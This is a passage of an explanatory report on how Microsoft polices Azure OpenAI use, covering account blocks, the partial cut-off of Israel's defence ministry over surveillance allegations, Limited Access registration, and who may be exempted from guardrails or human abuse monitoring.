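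The charity struggled to get the block reviewed. With its cheap "Developer" support plan, it could not open a ticket on the Azure website or through the command line. Microsoft's virtual agent sent it back to the public forum. The charity stopped its traffic, added limits on its software and asked Microsoft what had triggered the block. No reply appears on its forum post.

Both blocks look different from the documented process. Neither customer mentions an email explaining a confirmed violation or a chance to respond before losing access. The suspected triggers also concern the timing and origin of requests more than harmful content. Such signals can indicate a stolen key, so blocking first may make sense, and the Acceptable Use Policy allows immediate suspension when Microsoft thinks it necessary. But blocking first makes a quick appeal more important, and the charity could not find one.

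These are two customers' own accounts, so they can't show how often Microsoft blocks harmless users. Neither thread records whether Microsoft restored access.

### The Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft's decision to cut off part of Israel's defence ministry is much better documented. The case began in February 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), a later AP story carried by Manila Bulletin, says the agency had drawn on internal Microsoft data showing heavy use of AI translation.

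In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services to the ministry, and said the Acceptable Use Policy and the code applied to those services. The company had reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of employees, with help from an outside firm. It found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

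The findings changed after a more specific allegation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) identifies the agency as Unit 8200 and cites intelligence sources' claims that the military used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

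On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. He cited the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages.

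Smith relied on a rule against mass surveillance of civilians, which he attributed to Microsoft's standard terms of service. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the case, attributes such prohibitions to the Acceptable Use Policy and the code. Neither document uses the phrase "mass surveillance" in the versions described earlier. The closest provisions are the code's bans on unlawful surveillance and on ongoing surveillance without consent, and the policy's ban on violating other people's rights. Because the code covers only AI services, Microsoft probably relied on the policy when it disabled ordinary storage.

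The investigators did not look at the stored data. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", and credited the Guardian with sources whose information the company could not obtain itself. During routine abuse monitoring, however, Microsoft employees can read an ordinary business's Azure OpenAI prompts because a classifier flagged them, even though the company did not read a military customer's content after a serious public allegation.

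Treating the two differently is arguably reasonable. Abuse monitoring retrieves individual exchanges under a process Microsoft has described to customers. Opening a government's stored files would be far more intrusive and could make other customers doubt the privacy of their own. But the policy meant that Microsoft could confirm only parts of the allegation.

Microsoft does not say that abuse monitoring played any role in the case. This does not show that the monitoring failed, because the company has not said whether the ministry's AI services included Azure OpenAI. Even if they did, a classifier for violence or hate might flag very little in the translations of thousands of everyday phone calls.

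Microsoft told the ministry about the decision and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft kept supplying other services, which is consistent with its policy of suspending no more than necessary. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated the decision as a sign that technology companies can restrict state surveillance. That power is limited because customers can switch providers, and the Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

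The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (5 June 2026) reported that Microsoft had concluded its inquiry and that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies and a closer look at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. It also promised staff more guidance, and had already opened a channel for reporting concerns anonymously.

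The company's final account does not mention changes at its Israeli subsidiary. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May that the country manager and several managers in the governance department had left after an internal investigation. According to the newspaper, investigators had examined use by other military units and whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work. Globes expected the ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

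## Which customers can be exempted, and from what

Microsoft can exempt a customer from part of its abuse monitoring, or let the customer turn off some guardrails. It does both through Limited Access, an approval scheme that once covered every Azure OpenAI customer.

### How Limited Access shrank

When Microsoft opened Azure OpenAI to businesses in January 2023, developers had to apply and describe their intended use, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023). The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* still restricted the service to approved businesses, which had to declare every use case and submit another form to add one. For example, a retailer approved for a customer service chatbot could not use the same models to screen job applicants until it had declared that use too.

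Microsoft soon dropped the general registration requirement. On 24 September 2024, a customer in the forum thread *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* (Shitrit, 2024) quoted new documentation that made all Azure customers eligible. Microsoft took longer to update other pages. Azure OpenAI's code of conduct still required registration that November, and Microsoft's Limited Access FAQ still listed the whole service in July 2025. By April 2026, Microsoft had corrected the FAQ to say that standard use needs no registration.

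Some of the newest models still needed approval. In September 2024, Microsoft required registration for o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models designed for harder reasoning (Microsoft, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, 2025). A year later it required registration for GPT-5 but not for the smaller versions or the chat version (Microsoft, 2025). On 3 September 2026, Sweetman and Moneypenny announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's new model would start rolling out through Limited Access. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A generally available model may still require registration, so customers have to check each one.

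Ending general registration made the service much easier to start using. It also meant that Microsoft relied less on what applicants wrote and more on what they did. This helps against dishonest customers, who are unlikely to disclose plans such as collecting invented debts.

But Microsoft gave up a chance to question an honest customer's risky plan before launch. Under the old scheme, a hospital would have had to declare a tool that ranks patients for treatment. Now Microsoft might never learn of it, because a classifier for violence or hate would treat its prompts as ordinary medical text. Declarations also let Microsoft compare customers' later behaviour with their stated uses. How much protection this provided depends on how carefully Microsoft vetted the forms, which its documentation barely covers.

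For the services and settings that remain under Limited Access, Microsoft's Azure terms of September 2026 restrict customers to the uses on their registration form. Microsoft can ask a customer to confirm that its information is still accurate, and the customer has ten business days to respond. If the customer breaks the Limited Access terms, Microsoft can suspend access without notice, though only as far as reasonably necessary. A customer that merely stops meeting the eligibility criteria normally gets 12 months' notice.

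### Two separate exemptions

Any customer can adjust how strictly the guardrails treat hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only customers approved for "modified guardrails" can turn the guardrails partly or fully off.

The threshold settings are easy to misread. In its June 2026 guide, Microsoft says "Low" flags content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, but also calls it the least restrictive. Customers should therefore test their settings before relying on them.

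Modified abuse monitoring requires separate approval. For customers who have it, Microsoft does not store prompts and completions for human review or carry out that review. Customers can apply for either exemption or both.

| | No exemption | Modified guardrails | Modified abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails can block a prompt | Yes | Only for risks still switched on | Yes |
| An AI model can review a flagged prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
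| Microsoft can store the prompt for human review | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Microsoft employee can read it for abuse monitoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| The code's content rules apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A crime publisher needs modified guardrails if its manuscripts keep getting blocked, and modified abuse monitoring if it is worried about Microsoft employees reading them before publication.

### A law firm with confidential files

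Suppose a criminal defence firm uses Azure OpenAI to summarise witness statements. By default, the Azure terms allow Microsoft to "temporarily store" prompts and completions, without limiting this to a sample, and Microsoft employees may read flagged ones. If the firm decides that its duty of confidentiality rules this out, it can apply for modified abuse monitoring.

Suppose Microsoft exempts a law firm from human review, and one of its lawyers submits a statement describing a stabbing. The guardrail still labels the text as violent and may block it. According to Microsoft's privacy page, an AI model may also review the prompt and completion during processing. But Microsoft does not store them for human review, and no employee reads them for that purpose.

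If the firm handles many violent cases, the automated system could wrongly flag its work as abuse. When automated review detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access and may also ask the customer to accept human review again, to reduce the risk of further restrictions. The firm would have to choose between letting Microsoft employees see its clients' files and risking the loss of the service.

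The exemption also removes the human reviewer, who might have recognised the stabbings as evidence in court cases and cleared the firm. Microsoft advises exempt customers to be ready to respond to its notices, so the firm could prepare an explanation of its work that reveals nothing about its clients.

Even with the exemption, optional features such as the Responses API still save conversations. The exemption applies to a particular Azure subscription, so a lawyer testing an idea under another subscription may not have it.

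Preview features are also a risk because they can follow their own storage rules. In August 2024, Microsoft opened a test area for new models where abuse monitoring applied to everyone, even customers approved to modify it.

To confirm the exemption, the firm can open its Foundry resource in the Azure portal and select "JSON View" on the Overview page. The list of capabilities should include "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If storage for abuse monitoring is still on, the entry does not appear. The firm can also check this from the command line. The setting covers only storage for abuse monitoring, so the firm has to check for saved conversations separately.

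### Advanced models and high-risk content

An exemption for one model may not carry over to a newer one. Microsoft's June 2026 page on Limited Access warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring, but it doesn't name the models or give the criteria. The likely reason is that a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Stricter criteria could leave the law firm using an older model for confidential cases while it waits for approval to use a better one.

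On 1 April 2026 Microsoft added "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" to the Limited Access list. In the September terms, the phrase follows modified content filtering and abuse monitoring in the same entry, so customers probably need approval to change these guardrails too. Neither the change log nor the Azure terms define high-risk content or link it to the High-Risk Use clause on dangerous failures.

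### What turning off filters does to copyright protection

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims over a model's output. Under the August 2026 Product Terms, this promise applies only if the customer has not "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with" the content filters or other safety systems while producing the output. The customer also needs sufficient rights to its input, and must not use the output in a way it should know is likely to infringe someone's rights. The promise does not cover trademark claims.

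Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets additional requirements for Azure OpenAI customers. They must include an instruction against copyright infringement in the application's metaprompt, test the application for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone makes a claim.

Applications that generate text or code must have the jailbreak filter on and set to block. Text applications also need a blocking filter for protected material, which checks for text copied from other people's work. Code applications may set this filter to flag matches instead of blocking them, as long as the customer follows any licence cited for the match.

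It is unclear whether a customer loses this protection by turning off a filter with Microsoft's approval. The Product Terms contain no exception for approved changes, and a filter turned off with permission is still disabled in the ordinary sense. The customer could argue that the list of mitigations names only particular filters, which would make little sense if all of them had to stay on. However, the Product Terms require customers to meet both conditions.

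A publisher that turned off only the violence filter could therefore plausibly argue that it was still protected. If it turned off the jailbreak filter in a writing tool, it would almost certainly lose protection for the tool's output. Adjusting a threshold is probably safe, since Microsoft lets every customer do it. The effect of modified abuse monitoring is less clear, because neither document mentions it but "other safety systems" could include it.

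### Confidentiality and weaker detection

Microsoft has had similar concerns about its own data. In June 2026 it limited its employees' use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Anthropic required data to be stored for at least 30 days, and flagged content for up to two years. A law firm has at least as much reason to be cautious, because it holds other people's secrets and may have a legal duty to protect them.

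However, Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, though it gives no figures. False alarms mainly hurt the exempt customer, which chose to take that risk, but missed abuse can hurt people who had no say in the matter. The case for an exemption is therefore weaker when misuse would be easy or especially harmful.

The November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said explicitly that the exemption was for customers with sensitive, confidential or legally regulated data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low". By July 2025, Microsoft had dropped the condition about low risk and described customers who had highly sensitive or confidential data, or who otherwise did not want, or had no right, to allow storage and human review.

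Both passages describe who might want an exemption, so Microsoft may still consider the risk of misuse when it decides whether to grant one. Dropping the condition is also easier to defend now that an AI model can review an exempt customer's prompts, because flagged prompts from these customers apparently got no second check before.

The exemption seems reasonable for a customer like the law firm, which has a strong need for confidentiality and little apparent reason to misuse the model. It is harder to justify for a customer whose only reason is that it prefers not to be monitored.

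### Who gets approved

In June 2026 Microsoft limited both exemptions to managed customers, who have an assigned Microsoft account team, and customers in an "eligible program". It did not name the programs on its Limited Access page, and it applied further requirements. Adding the programs widened the rule slightly, since in July 2024 Microsoft had considered only managed customers and partners.

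In its July 2025 FAQ, Microsoft says it isn't accepting requests to become a managed customer, but it invites unmanaged customers to apply for Limited Access anyway and offers to tell them about any eligibility programs. It promises a response within five to ten business days, though some reviews take longer. In the April 2026 version, Microsoft tells rejected applicants to contact their Microsoft account team about these programs, but some applicants are rejected because they don't have an account team.

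*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes how this rule affected Bell's startup, which handles sensitive material. The startup had already relaxed its filters as far as it could, but a guardrail still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the startup removed anything that could be misread. The startup applied for modified guardrails. On 3 May 2026 Bell reported that Microsoft had refused, giving the reason "Unmanaged" and saying it could not accept applications for managed status. Bell called the refusal "a serious blocker" after a year of development.

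Going through a Microsoft partner does not necessarily help. In *Access to Azure Face API denied*, Linares (2025) wrote on behalf of a reseller whose customer wanted to use Microsoft's facial recognition service, another Limited Access product. The customer had completed the form and verified its web domain, but Microsoft rejected it as an unmanaged customer.

Two refusals are too few to tell how many small organisations miss out on exemptions, but both follow from Microsoft's published rule. The rule makes some sense because people who want to abuse a model have good reason to ask for weaker filters or less monitoring, and Microsoft knows more about customers that work with an account team. Still, a close relationship does not guarantee good oversight, as the case of Israel's defence ministry suggests.

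Managed status is also a poor measure of how badly a customer needs an exemption. A two-lawyer practice can owe its clients the same confidentiality as an international firm, but only the larger firm is likely to have an account team. Unless the small practice gets into an eligible program, it has to accept possible human review or keep clients' confidential information out of its prompts.
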